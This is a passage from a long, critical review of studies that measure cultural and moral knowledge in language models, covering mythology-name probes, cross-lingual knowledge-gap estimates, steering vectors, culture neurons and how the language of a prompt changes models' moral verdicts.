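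The United States does not fit the pattern. It appears early in Llama-3.1-8B, but the decoder identifies it less often than it identifies Ethiopia, even though the model is unlikely to know less about American life than about Ethiopian life. Yu and colleagues connect the low score to earlier findings that models assume an American setting when a prompt names no country. If American life is the model's default, its hidden states may contain little that marks a question as American. The low score would then reflect familiarity, while Algeria's might reflect unfamiliarity, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score alone.

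When the decoder misidentified the culture for Llama-3.1-8B, it most often named Japan, and this was true for all ten countries. For Gemma-3-4B, it most often named the United States, even though it seldom recognized questions that really were about the United States. These defaults may come from the models, as the researchers believe, but the decoder is also a language model and may default to one answer when a hidden state provides little information.

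Other errors were close to the truth. For Algeria, they included North Africa, Morocco and France, and for Iran, they included the Middle East and Turkey. "North Africa" counts as wrong, so part of Algeria's low score comes from descriptions that were too broad.

The questions also name the country, so the scores measure how well the hidden states of the instruction that follows retain that name, not how much the model has stored about the country. Those hidden states could retain or lose "Algeria" regardless of how much the model has stored about Algerian food. To connect late identification with missing knowledge, researchers would need to compare questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong.

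An earlier version of the study, called CultureScope, seems to have reached a different conclusion. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) reports that CultureScope measured how entangled a model's knowledge of one culture was with its knowledge of dominant ones. CultureScope found less entanglement for less-documented cultures and explained this by the models knowing less about them. CulTrace reports more confusion for such cultures.

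A model that has learned only three facts about Algerian weddings has few facts to mix up with French ones, but it may also stop treating a question as one about Algeria. If so, low entanglement is a sign of missing knowledge, not of a clear representation. Researchers measuring clarity therefore also have to measure the amount of knowledge.

### Gods that models recognize but do not name

Chelombitko and colleagues make the strongest case that models have cultural knowledge they do not express. They took 27 roles from an index of folklore motifs, such as sun god, household spirit and magic weapon, and listed a name for each role in ten mythologies. The resulting 270 entries include Ukko, the Finnish thunder god, and Domovyk, the Ukrainian house spirit. They tested 18 open models with up to about 35 billion parameters in three ways:

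- **Probe.** The model reads a sentence such as "Ukko embodies the role of" followed by a description, with no mention of Finland. A linear probe then has to tell from the hidden states of the name which of the ten cultures it belongs to.
- **Multiple choice.** The model has to pick the name for a given culture and role from the ten names that fill the same role in the ten cultures.
- **Free generation.** The model has to produce the name when asked, for example, for the household god in Finnish mythology. An entry counts as correct if the model succeeds for at least three of five wordings.

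Guessing would give 10% on the probe and multiple-choice tests. The table shows the average and a few of the models.

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Average of 18 models | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

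In every model, the largest group of entries was names that the probe assigned to the right culture but the model failed to produce. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs in readout, the step from hidden states to words. They think more training text from underrepresented cultures would address the smaller part of the problem.

The numbers don't establish that the knowledge is stored but not expressed, because the probe's task is easier than the model's. The probe has to classify the name "Ukko" as Finnish, while the model has to produce "Ukko" when given "Finnish" and a role. Someone who has never read a Finnish myth could guess from the letters *ä* and *ö* that Väinämöinen is Finnish, but would still be unable to name the Finnish god of war.

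The researchers tested how accurate a classifier could be using spelling alone. It used only sequences of two to four letters in the names, with no language model, and was right 60% of the time. The average probe was only 19 percentage points more accurate, and for the smallest Gemma 4 model the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the models produced 26% of the names on average, the spelling classifier alone would put at least 34% of the entries in the group that the study counts as recognized but not produced.

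The multiple-choice test has a similar weakness. All ten options fill the same role, so a model only has to match a name to a culture. It can choose "Ukko" over "Zeus", "Perun" and "Lei Gong" without knowing what Ukko does. A harder test would offer several Finnish names, such as Ukko, Tuoni, Ilmarinen and Väinämöinen, and ask which is the thunder god. A model that passed this test but failed to produce the name would have the knowledge that free generation requires. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the drop from 0.67 to 0.26 comes from failure to express stored knowledge, missing knowledge of the roles, or both.

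The answer key makes the drop look larger. For the "thunder-god's weapon", it lists Zeus, a god, as the Greek answer, but Vajra, an actual weapon, as the Indian one. The Egyptian answer for the theft of fire is "Prometheus-equivalent", because Egypt has no such story. The study excludes four other entries from scoring for that reason, but not this one. The Chinese answer for "goddess of love/fertility" is Yue Lao, the Old Man under the Moon. A well-informed model would often fail to produce these answers, whereas the probe only has to identify which culture a name comes from.

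Some of the results on dominant cultures have a similar problem. When models chose the wrong option for a Roman entry, they picked the Greek counterpart 49% of the time. The researchers interpret this as defaulting to the dominant tradition. But the list gives the same name for Greece and Rome in five of the 27 roles, including the sun god (Apollo in both), so some of these errors may have been unavoidable.

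In free generation, models show little sign of collapsing onto a famous name. When a model got an entry wrong in all five wordings, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If models had stored the right name but a famous one kept displacing it, the same wrong name should keep coming up. Answers that vary with the wording look more like guesses.

Inside the model, the right name became a leading candidate for the next word only in the last 12% of layers, and swapping hidden states between prompts about different cultures had the largest effect in about the last quarter. These results show where a model selects a name, but every model has to select its next word near the end, so they don't show that earlier layers contained the right name and later ones suppressed it.

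The newer model Gemma-4-31B chose the right name 95% of the time, well above what spelling alone would allow, so it clearly links most of these names to their cultures. But a linear probe on the model reached only 69% accuracy. A linear probe can therefore miss much of what a model knows, and its accuracy is not an upper limit on what the model could express.

Asking in two languages gives better evidence that models have stored names they do not produce. The researchers repeated the questions in a modern language associated with each mythology, such as Finnish for Finnish mythology, Italian for Roman and Hindi for Indian. When an entry counted as correct if the model answered correctly in either language, accuracy was eight percentage points higher than in the better single language. A comparison with extra English wordings indicated that the gain came from switching languages and not just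 from asking more often. A model that names a Finnish spirit in Finnish but not in English must have stored the name, because the question doesn't contain it.

English worked much better for Greek and Egyptian gods, by 24 and 18 percentage points, while the local language worked slightly better for Finnish and Chinese ones, by six and seven. The researchers suggest that the better language is the one in which people mostly write about each mythology. The Finnish and Chinese differences may be mostly noise, because results for the Mesopotamian gods differed by four points even though both versions of the questions were in English.

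### Separating language skill from knowledge

A model that answers questions about Nepal worse in Nepali than in English may simply be worse at Nepali. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) try to remove this effect by asking two kinds of question in both English and the local language. Culture-neutral questions, which require no local knowledge, measure how much worse a model performs in the local language than in English. Local questions, mostly from national exams and regional tests, are subject to the same gap, but performance on them also depends on how well the model can draw on local knowledge in each language. Subtracting the gap on culture-neutral questions from the gap on local questions should leave only the effect of language on how well the model draws on local knowledge.

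The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so the researchers do not subtract raw scores. They use the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which estimates the difficulty *b* of each question and the ability *θ* of each model on the same scale:

*P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))*

Each model gets four values of *θ*, one for each combination of question type and language. A question has the same *b* in both languages, on the assumption that translation does not change its difficulty. The researchers then calculate

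*knowledge gap = (θ local questions, local language − θ local questions, English) − (θ neutral questions, local language − θ neutral questions, English)*

A positive result means that the local language helps with local questions, or at least hurts less than it does with neutral ones. The study covered 13 languages and about 80 models. The table groups the languages from least to best resourced.

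| Languages | Local minus English, neutral questions | Local minus English, local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model answers a neutral question correctly 80% of the time in English, the difference of −1.22 would reduce this to about 54% in Telugu or Nepali. For a question about India or Nepal, the difference of −0.27 would reduce it only to about 75%.

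The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor answers in a local language often result from weak language skill rather than missing knowledge. On this account, models have a local-language advantage that doesn't show in their raw scores but should appear as their language skills improve. The four leading commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, roughly fit this pattern, answering most local questions better in the local language than in English.

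Translation could also explain the pattern. The neutral questions come from a test written in English and were translated into the local languages, while the local questions were written in the local languages and the researchers had Claude translate them into English. If translation makes questions harder, for example by turning a familiar legal term into an awkward English phrase, a model would do worse on neutral questions in the local language and on local questions in English. Both effects would increase the knowledge gap, even for a model that can use its knowledge equally well in either language.

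Memorization would have the same effect, since a model may have seen the English test in English and the Greek exam in Greek. Native speakers checked the English translations and discarded poor ones, which limits the translation problem but not memorization. The remedy is to have speakers of each language write both kinds of questions and to translate in both directions, as proposed earlier for *umunthu*.

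The knowledge gap varied with a model's country of origin. Chinese models had a gap of 1.44 for Chinese, compared with 0.74 for all other models, and models from the United Arab Emirates had a gap of 1.25 for Arabic, compared with 0.65. This fits the idea that training on local text adds knowledge that is easier to use in the local language, though such text is also more likely to include old exam questions.

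Five models that developers had each adapted to a single language show that language skill and local knowledge can improve separately. All five did better on local questions in their target language than in English. The knowledge gap was larger than the average for general models in the three Greek and Polish models, but slightly smaller in the Persian and Arabic ones. For the Persian and Arabic models, adaptation seems to have improved their command of the language without making local knowledge any easier to use in it than in English.

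Even when measured correctly, the knowledge gap is a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has stored. It compares two languages within one model, so a model that has learned very little about Nepal can still have a large gap if it expresses that knowledge better in Nepali. The study also excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, which removes the cases where missing knowledge is most likely. All its questions were multiple-choice, and the mythology study found that models can recognize many answers they do not produce.

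### When one word changes the answer

If adding only a country's name to a prompt improves a model's answer, the model must already have had the knowledge. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

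They tested this more widely with questions that offer an American and a local option, such as which of two names is more likely. In the explicit condition, the prompt is in English and begins with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey." In the implicit condition, the prompt is in Turkish and names no country. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions is called the explicit–implicit gap. It was above 10 percentage points for most combinations of seven models and five languages, and reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 35 points for the 9-billion version.

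Replacing the sentence about living in a country with a single word from the culture, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, also greatly reduced the gap for all models and languages.

Some of the gap is unrelated to culture. The explicit prompts are in English and the implicit ones are not, so a model's weak Bengali also widens the gap for Bengali. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. These refusals are reasonable, since a French speaker may live in Paris, Dakar or Montreal.

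The questions also require little knowledge. Once a prompt mentions Turkey, a model can do well just by rejecting the American option. So the results show that models can apply basic cultural knowledge when the prompt names the culture, but not that they store much knowledge about Turkey.

The American results suggest that the gap does not depend on how well documented a culture is. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the American questions was 60% without context and 90% when the prompt named the United States, an increase similar to those for the other countries. A shortage of text about America cannot plausibly explain this increase. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that models treat English as a universal language rather than as a sign of an American setting.

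They also achieved part of the effect of naming the country without changing the prompt. They built a concept vector from prompts that named a country and prompts that did not, and added it while Gemma 2 9B answered. On questions about cities, the share of local answers rose from 43% to 80%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country. On questions from an existing test of cultural knowledge, the vector raised the share only from 75% to 77%, compared with 86% when the prompt named the country.

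A vector averaged over all but one of the cultures in the study also helped with the one left out. For Russia, it raised the share of local answers from 55% to 69%, compared with 86% for naming the country. The vector seems to encode something like "answer for the place this language suggests". Since no Russian examples went into it, any Russian knowledge in the answers must come from the model. In questions with only two options, the vector might just steer the model away from the American answer, but it gave a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures, which makes this less likely.

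When models wrote short stories, those written with an explicit country were more alike and, according to another model acting as judge, more stereotypical. Stories written with the vector were more varied than those and were judged less stereotypical. So a prompt that names a country may draw out only a narrow selection of what the model has stored. This would be a serious drawback for moral concepts, since a prompt that mentions Malawi might produce little beyond the version of *umunthu* found in books of proverbs.

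### What neurons add

Researchers study neurons to find where a model stores cultural knowledge. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes while producing the next hidden state. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron by multiplying its value by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that value. The score approximates how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. They then excluded neurons that help with the question format or merely respond to country names.

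The remaining neurons, less than 1% of the total, were mostly in the early and middle layers. Setting them to zero greatly reduced the models' accuracy on cultural questions. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy on everyday questions about 16 countries fell from 66% to 36%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Scores on general language tests fell less in most models.

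The researchers had found these neurons with questions about food, work and sport, but removing them also hurt performance on social norms. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy at judging whether behavior is acceptable in a given country fell from 59% to 52%, and a score for predicting answers to the World Values Survey fell from 64 to 58. Knowledge of foods and knowledge of norms therefore seem to depend on some of the same neurons. But the effect on norms was much smaller, and in two of the six models the survey score rose slightly, so results about food may apply only partly to morality.

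Even the most important of these neurons in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 29% of the questions the researchers examined. The researchers interpret this as a sign that such neurons store particular pieces of knowledge and do not act as a general switch for culture. Neurons tied to one country also affected answers about related countries. Removing the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, followed by those about Spain. A country with little text of its own might therefore benefit from what a model has learned about related countries, or get answers that fit those countries better.

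In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons that become active on text from one culture but seldom on text from others. They found these neurons mainly in the upper layers, and found more for Persian and Danish than for English. English-language culture is so common in the training text that neurons useful for it may also be active on most other text, so they would not count as specific to English. The higher count for Persian is therefore not evidence that the models know Persian culture better.

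Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the upper-layer result in Gemma 3 12B, and removing neurons found with the original method hardly changed test scores. They suggest that these neurons respond to typical words rather than cultural knowledge. Their own method seems better suited to finding where a model stores cultural knowledge, because it selects neurons by their effect on correct answers.

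Neuron studies also offer evidence about why a model's knowledge might be available in only one language. *Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traced the paths of internal features that Gemma 2 2B used to complete 50 statements about everyday culture, with versions for seven countries. The paths for the same country in English and in Spanish overlapped by only 2% or 3%. The overlap was 56% between the United States and the United Kingdom in English, and 19% for less similar countries, such as the United States and Spain.

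Some of this is inevitable, since an English sentence shares fewer words with a Spanish sentence than with another English one. The model is also small. Yamamoto and colleagues found that neurons identified with English questions mattered in other languages, so models share some cultural knowledge across languages. Separate paths would still help explain why asking in two languages recovered more names in the mythology study.

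### When each explanation fits

A model has stored knowledge without expressing it if a hint that does not contain the answer is enough for the model to produce it. GPT-4o's green pumpkin passes this test, as does a spirit's name that a model gives in Finnish but not in English. Multiple choice is a weaker test because the answer is among the options, and a model may pick it by its spelling or by eliminating the others.

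The evidence that a model lacks knowledge of a culture is strongest when it fails despite every reasonable hint. To test for this, researchers would name the country, ask in both English and the local language, offer options that differ only in the relevant detail, and check whether the wrong answers change with the wording. No study covered here does all of this. The closest is the food study that traced OLMo-7B's answers to its training text. Its prompts named the culture, and the model still produced only generic or borrowed dishes for Trinidad.

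The choice of cultures in these studies probably makes unexpressed knowledge look more common than it is. The mythology study left out sub-Saharan African, Native American and Polynesian traditions because the researchers could not document enough entries to their standard. *The Masked Advantage* includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa. The least-documented language in the explicit–implicit study is Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers, so the study's results are a poor guide to languages as scarce in training text as Chichewa.

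Knowledge can also be partly missing and partly stored but not expressed. A model may have stored that Ukko is a Finnish god but not that he is linked to thunder, and still fail to name him when asked only for a Finnish god. Better prompting would then recover his name but not his link to thunder. This may be usual for cultures with a moderate amount of text, since models can learn from passing mentions that a name belongs to a culture but need fuller passages to learn the details.

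For moral concepts, missing knowledge and unexpressed knowledge would lead to different answers in particular cases. Suppose a Brahmin user asks whether to get a haircut a week after his father's death, and the model gives only practical advice. If it brings up the mourning rule once the prompt mentions his community, the rule was stored but the first prompt did not bring it out. If it then says only that he should "respect family traditions", or describes a Jewish custom instead, it probably never learned the rule well enough.

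## How the language of the question changes moral judgments

If someone asks a model in Hindi whether a police officer should arrest his own cousin on weak evidence, the model might apply ideas about duty and family learned from Hindi text, or it might apply ideas learned mostly from English and phrase the answer in Hindi. The 16-language study of concept vectors makes the second possibility plausible, since vectors from a model's dominant languages often sorted sentences in other languages well. A change in judgment between languages doesn't show which it did, because the model may have misread the dilemma in Hindi. Researchers also have to check whether the answers move toward those of Hindi speakers.

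### Thirteen models in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* makes this comparison on the largest scale. The researchers tested 13 open models, each with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Each model read a scenario, reasoned about it step by step in the same language, and chose one of two answers.

The correct answers, or labels, came from three groups of people. English speakers labeled ETHICS, a test with more than 130,000 items, and MoralExceptQA, which has 148 scenarios about when to break a rule. Chinese annotators labeled CMoralEval. Speakers of each of the six languages judged the same UniMoral dilemmas, and the researchers used the majority choice on 194 dilemmas per language.

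They scored the models by weighted F1. For each of the two answers, let *P* be how often the model is right when it gives that answer, and *R* the share of items with that correct answer that it gets right. Then

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

The weighted score averages the two values, with more weight on the answer that is correct more often. When both answers are correct about equally often, as in UniMoral, guessing scores about 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 0.33.

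English had the highest average on every test with English labels, as one would expect. On the test with Chinese labels, English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese all averaged between 0.46 and 0.52. This is close to guessing, so the test provides little evidence about which language works best.

The native labels should be more informative. The table shows the average on UniMoral and the scores of three models. Its last column shows how one of them did on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which the researchers had translated from English.

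| Language | Average of 13 models | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Gemma-4-26B, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

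The researchers conclude that models judge best in English even by native standards, and that neither translation nor the origin of the labels can explain this. Individual models' scores support this conclusion much less than the averages do. Seven of the 13 models scored highest in a language other than English. Llama-3.1-8B did better in Arabic and Hindi than in English.

### What the low scores measure

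The average Hindi score of 0.32 is worse than guessing. Two Llama models scored 0.70 or more, and the other 11 scored 0.35 or less. A model that had learned nothing about Hindi speakers' morality should still get about half of the dilemmas right, so something else must have gone wrong. Some models may have given the same answer almost every time, or given answers that the scoring program couldn't read. In one example from the study, the Hindi reply contained no usable verdict. The researchers do not say how they scored such replies.

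Weak language skill is an obvious possible explanation for the differences between languages. *The Masked Advantage* accounted for it with culture-neutral questions. This study has none, but the translated commonsense test gives some idea of how well models read each language. Gemma-4-26B scored 0.93 on it in Hindi, so it can read Hindi moral scenarios. It may have seen the English originals in training, but it would still have to understand the Hindi to recognize them. The same model, also in Hindi, scored 0.88 on the justice part of ETHICS and 0.13 on the duties part. Its reading ability can't vary that much between sets of questions, so the wording of the prompts or the format of the answers is a more likely cause of the gap.

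Misunderstanding seems to explain some individual errors. In one item, a person stops exercising because their trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. One model accepted this reason in four languages but rejected it in Arabic. Its explanation was that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. This explanation contradicts the verdict, since it gives a reason to stop exercising with her, and nothing in it suggests a distinctively Arab view of excuses.

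Label noise is a weaker explanation for scores as low as 0.13, because random errors in the labels pull scores toward 0.5. The labels are still noisy, since only three people judged each dilemma in each language. If 60% of Hindi speakers would choose one option, the majority of three randomly chosen speakers will favor it only 65% of the time, so even a perfect model of the population would miss many such items.

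Noise could still explain part of the smaller gaps. On UniMoral, the models' answers in English, Spanish and Russian differed from one another on only 9% to 13% of dilemmas. The average score fell from 0.75 in English to 0.57 in Russian, more than those changed answers could cause if the labels were the same. The rest of the drop must come from differences between the English and Russian labels, or from replies without a usable verdict. So models seem to give mostly the same answers in these three languages, whether or not the speakers do. Shared concepts would produce this pattern, but three judges per dilemma are too few to show how much of the difference between the labels is real disagreement.

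Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who built the UniMoral dataset, report in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* that only its judgments are native to each language. They had a Llama model write most of the dilemmas in English, based on 16 classic ones from moral psychology, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and took the others from Reddit posts. A translation program then put all the dilemmas into the other five languages, and people checked the results. *One Model, Many Morals*, however, describes the scenarios as collected independently in each language, without translation.

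The checks missed an error in one of the published examples, the dilemma about the police officer and his cousin. In English, the second option is to hold off on the arrest and investigate further, with some risks. The Chinese version lists only the risks, so a Chinese participant who wanted the officer to keep investigating had no option that described this.

UniMoral therefore tests whether a model can predict how Hindi speakers on an online research platform would resolve dilemmas first written in English. Like the translated tests of concept vectors, it can't detect moral concerns that the English originals leave out.

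### Similar reasons in different languages

A model's explanations could show whether it uses different concepts across languages even when its verdicts agree. The researchers had another model rate how strongly each explanation from Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, relied on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on people's well-being, received the most weight in five of the six languages (38% to 56%). In Hindi, duty-based ethics received the most, at 38%. The researchers interpret these results as mostly shared, Western-oriented reasoning. They see Hindi as a partial exception that fits earlier work on duty and community in South Asia.

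The prompts may have produced some of this similarity. Those for three of the five parts of ETHICS name the theory that the model should apply. The Hindi prompt for one part, for example, begins by telling the model that it is an expert in utilitarian ethics. A fairer comparison would use only prompts that mention no theory. The weights also count every item equally, so the largest tests dominate. The ratings behind the Hindi exception are somewhat less reliable, too. Compared with an expert's ratings of 20 explanations in each language, the rating model's average error was 0.14 for Hindi and 0.07 for English.

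The researchers also tested whether moral words in a scenario predicted the verdict across about 265,000 decisions. They used an English dictionary that gives the probability that a word signals each of the five moral foundations, and translated it into the other languages. In English, Russian and Chinese, words about care and fairness made models more likely to permit an act, and words about loyalty, authority and sanctity made them less likely to. The other three languages did not follow this pattern. In Hindi, for example, loyalty words made models much more likely to permit an act.

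Mistakes in the translated dictionary could explain these differences. To check, the researchers translated the words back into English and measured their similarity to the originals. Similarity was lowest for Arabic (0.68) and highest for Hindi (0.81), with Chinese at 0.74. If bad translation caused the unusual patterns, Hindi should look more like English than Chinese does, but Chinese looks more like English. But this check only covers a word's general meaning. The probabilities came from English readers, and a Hindi word for "obedience" may have a different moral weight even when the translation is correct.

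In the most direct comparison with human values, the researchers tested whether UniMoral participants' scores on moral questionnaires predicted the models' choices, for five moral foundations in each of six languages. Only four of the 30 associations were statistically significant, when one or two would be expected by chance, and none of the four involved care.

This is weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems. The scores for each dilemma come from the people who judged it, and the model was not given those scores. If participants were assigned dilemmas roughly at random, even a model that perfectly predicted Hindi speakers' majority choices would be unlikely to choose differently on dilemmas that a few especially loyal participants had judged. People's stated values may also predict their choices in these dilemmas poorly. When Kumar and Jurgens gave three small models a participant's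 questionnaire scores, the models predicted that person's choices no better than chance.

### Tracing answers to training text

If a model reasons similarly in Hindi and English, it may have learned from similar text in both languages. To check this, the researchers traced the answers of OLMo-2-32B, whose training text is public, with a tool called OLMoTrace. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens for exact matches in five steps:

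1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text.
2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. It keeps at most about five stretches per 100 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches.
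5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer as a whole.

The researchers traced about 26,000 English answers and 7,000 in other languages. They report that only about 3% of the English text matched training documents word for word, with similar figures in the other languages, and that correct and incorrect answers matched equally often. They conclude that the model abstracts its moral judgments from many sources rather than copying them.

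Most of these sources were in the same language as the answer. Among matched documents with a web address, the share was 97% for English answers, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish, and higher still for Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

This counts against the idea that local text gives a model local moral concepts. If it did, a model that draws on Russian pages for its Russian answers should also reason more like Russians. If the model's reasoning stays much the same when its sources change, the local text may be supplying the wording while the moral concepts come from elsewhere, probably the much larger amount of English text.

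Alternatively, the local pages may contain little about local morality. The most common source for Chinese answers was an essay-writing service's article for students in New Zealand about executives' self-interest. Other sources were about video games and the design of a restaurant. Adding more Chinese text of this kind would improve the model's Chinese but teach it little about what Chinese people consider wrong.

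The argument has a serious gap because the two findings come from different models. The researchers compared reasoning across languages in Qwen3.5-27B but traced the sources of OLMo-2-32B, which is trained mostly on English. Nobody has shown that a single model draws on local sources while sharing its reasoning across languages.

Answers also match sources in their own language partly because of the method. OLMoTrace can match a Hindi phrase only to a document that contains the same Hindi words, so if the model learned an idea from English philosophy and expressed it in Hindi, the tool could not find the English source. Even so, nine of the ten most frequent sources for Hindi answers are in English, and only one of the top ten for Spanish answers is entirely in Spanish. These pages account for a small part of all matches, but they fit poorly with the high percentages for local languages.

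The 3% figure is also hard to interpret. OLMoTrace keeps only the most distinctive matches, so the true amount of matching text must be higher. The researchers also call their measure "span density", which suggests that it counts matched stretches of text per token. If so, the tool's settings would have kept the figure below about 5% no matter how much the model copied.

Exact matching also misses text the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at finding the true source. Moral advice is usually much easier to rephrase than code.

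Liu and colleagues warn against treating matched documents as causes of an answer. A phrase such as "the greatest good for the greatest number" may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any one of them. As with the link between frequency and linear encoding, establishing causation would require retraining the model. Some methods estimate a document's effect without retraining, but they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

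### The language of the dilemma and the language of reasoning

When a model receives a dilemma in Chinese and reasons in Chinese, either the input language or the reasoning language could change its verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated these two effects in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. Nine models judged 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval. They judged each dilemma in four conditions, with the story in English or Chinese and the reasoning in English or Chinese.

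Let *Y(s, r)* be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model blames the narrator when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*. The effect of the reasoning language is

*½ (|Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)|)*

The effect of the story language is calculated the same way, with the reasoning language held fixed. Ernie, a Chinese model, shows the difference between the two effects most clearly. On the Reddit dilemmas, it blamed the narrator 55% of the time when the story and the reasoning were both in English. Putting only the story into Chinese raised this to 57%, while putting only the reasoning into Chinese lowered it to 34%.

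On average, switching the reasoning language changed the rate of blame by 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.9 on the Chinese ones, while switching the story language changed it by 3.5 and 3.3. The first effect is roughly twice the second, though the rates that Li and colleagues list for each model give ratios of about 1.6 and 3. Ernie also strongly affects the average. In a replication on the Reddit dilemmas with Google Translate, the reasoning language changed the rate by 7.8 points and the story language by 3.4 across eight models, but by 4.9 and 2.9 without Ernie. The reasoning language had the larger effect in each of these calculations.

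On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, it flipped clearly more in four of the nine models. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so if a Chinese translation makes a model blame ten more narrators and excuse ten it had blamed, its overall rate of blame stays the same. Reasoning in Chinese more often moves verdicts in one direction, usually toward leniency, so fewer of those flips cancel out.

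Li and colleagues tested whether the models had switched to different moral concepts. They rated how strongly each dilemma involved care, equality, loyalty and other concerns, then estimated how much each concern affected a model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across the four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues think the models' priorities stay the same while the harshness of their judgments changes.

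This is probably the best behavioral evidence for shared concepts, at least between English and Chinese. But it covers only broad categories, so it would miss any difference in what a model takes loyalty to require in each language. The researchers did split authority into family and institutional authority, but they did so because the Reddit dilemmas mostly involve conflicts within families, while the Chinese ones mostly involve workplaces and other institutions. The split slightly improved predictions of the models' verdicts in both languages.

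The effect of the reasoning language may come partly from cultural cues and the length of the reasoning. One of the instructions was "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which suggests a culture as well as a language. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Some models did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. When the researchers kept only the models that mostly followed it, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell to 1.6.

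The study also can't show that reasoning in Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese people. The narrator was at fault in half of the Chinese dilemmas according to the human labels, but in only 30% according to the models. Greater leniency in Chinese would therefore usually move the models further from the human labels.

### Whether multilingual models make moral views more alike

If models carry similar moral concepts from one language to another, people in different countries may receive more similar moral advice than they would give one another. Researchers call this loss of variety moral homogenization. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested for it in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, using 13 questions that the World Values Survey shares with its European counterpart. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, each question ten times in every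 language the surveys used. For countries with several survey languages, they averaged the answers across languages, weighted by how many people had responded in each.

They then measured the moral distance between each pair of countries. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average answers of two countries to question *i*, on the survey's scale from 1 to 10, and both answered *n* questions, the distance is

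*d = √( (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )*

Distances between countries were calculated from both the survey answers and the model's answers. The model answered differently in different languages, but the distances between WEIRD and other countries were generally smaller in its answers than in the surveys. Distances within each group were mostly the same or slightly larger. The model's answers were closest to the survey results in English-speaking and Western European countries.

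The pattern depended on the topic. The model condemned bribery and tax cheating almost equally in every language, and more strongly than most populations do. On subjects such as abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries, and these questions produced most of the convergence. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than the survey answers did. Vicario and colleagues suggest the model is sensitive to how each language version describes the violence.

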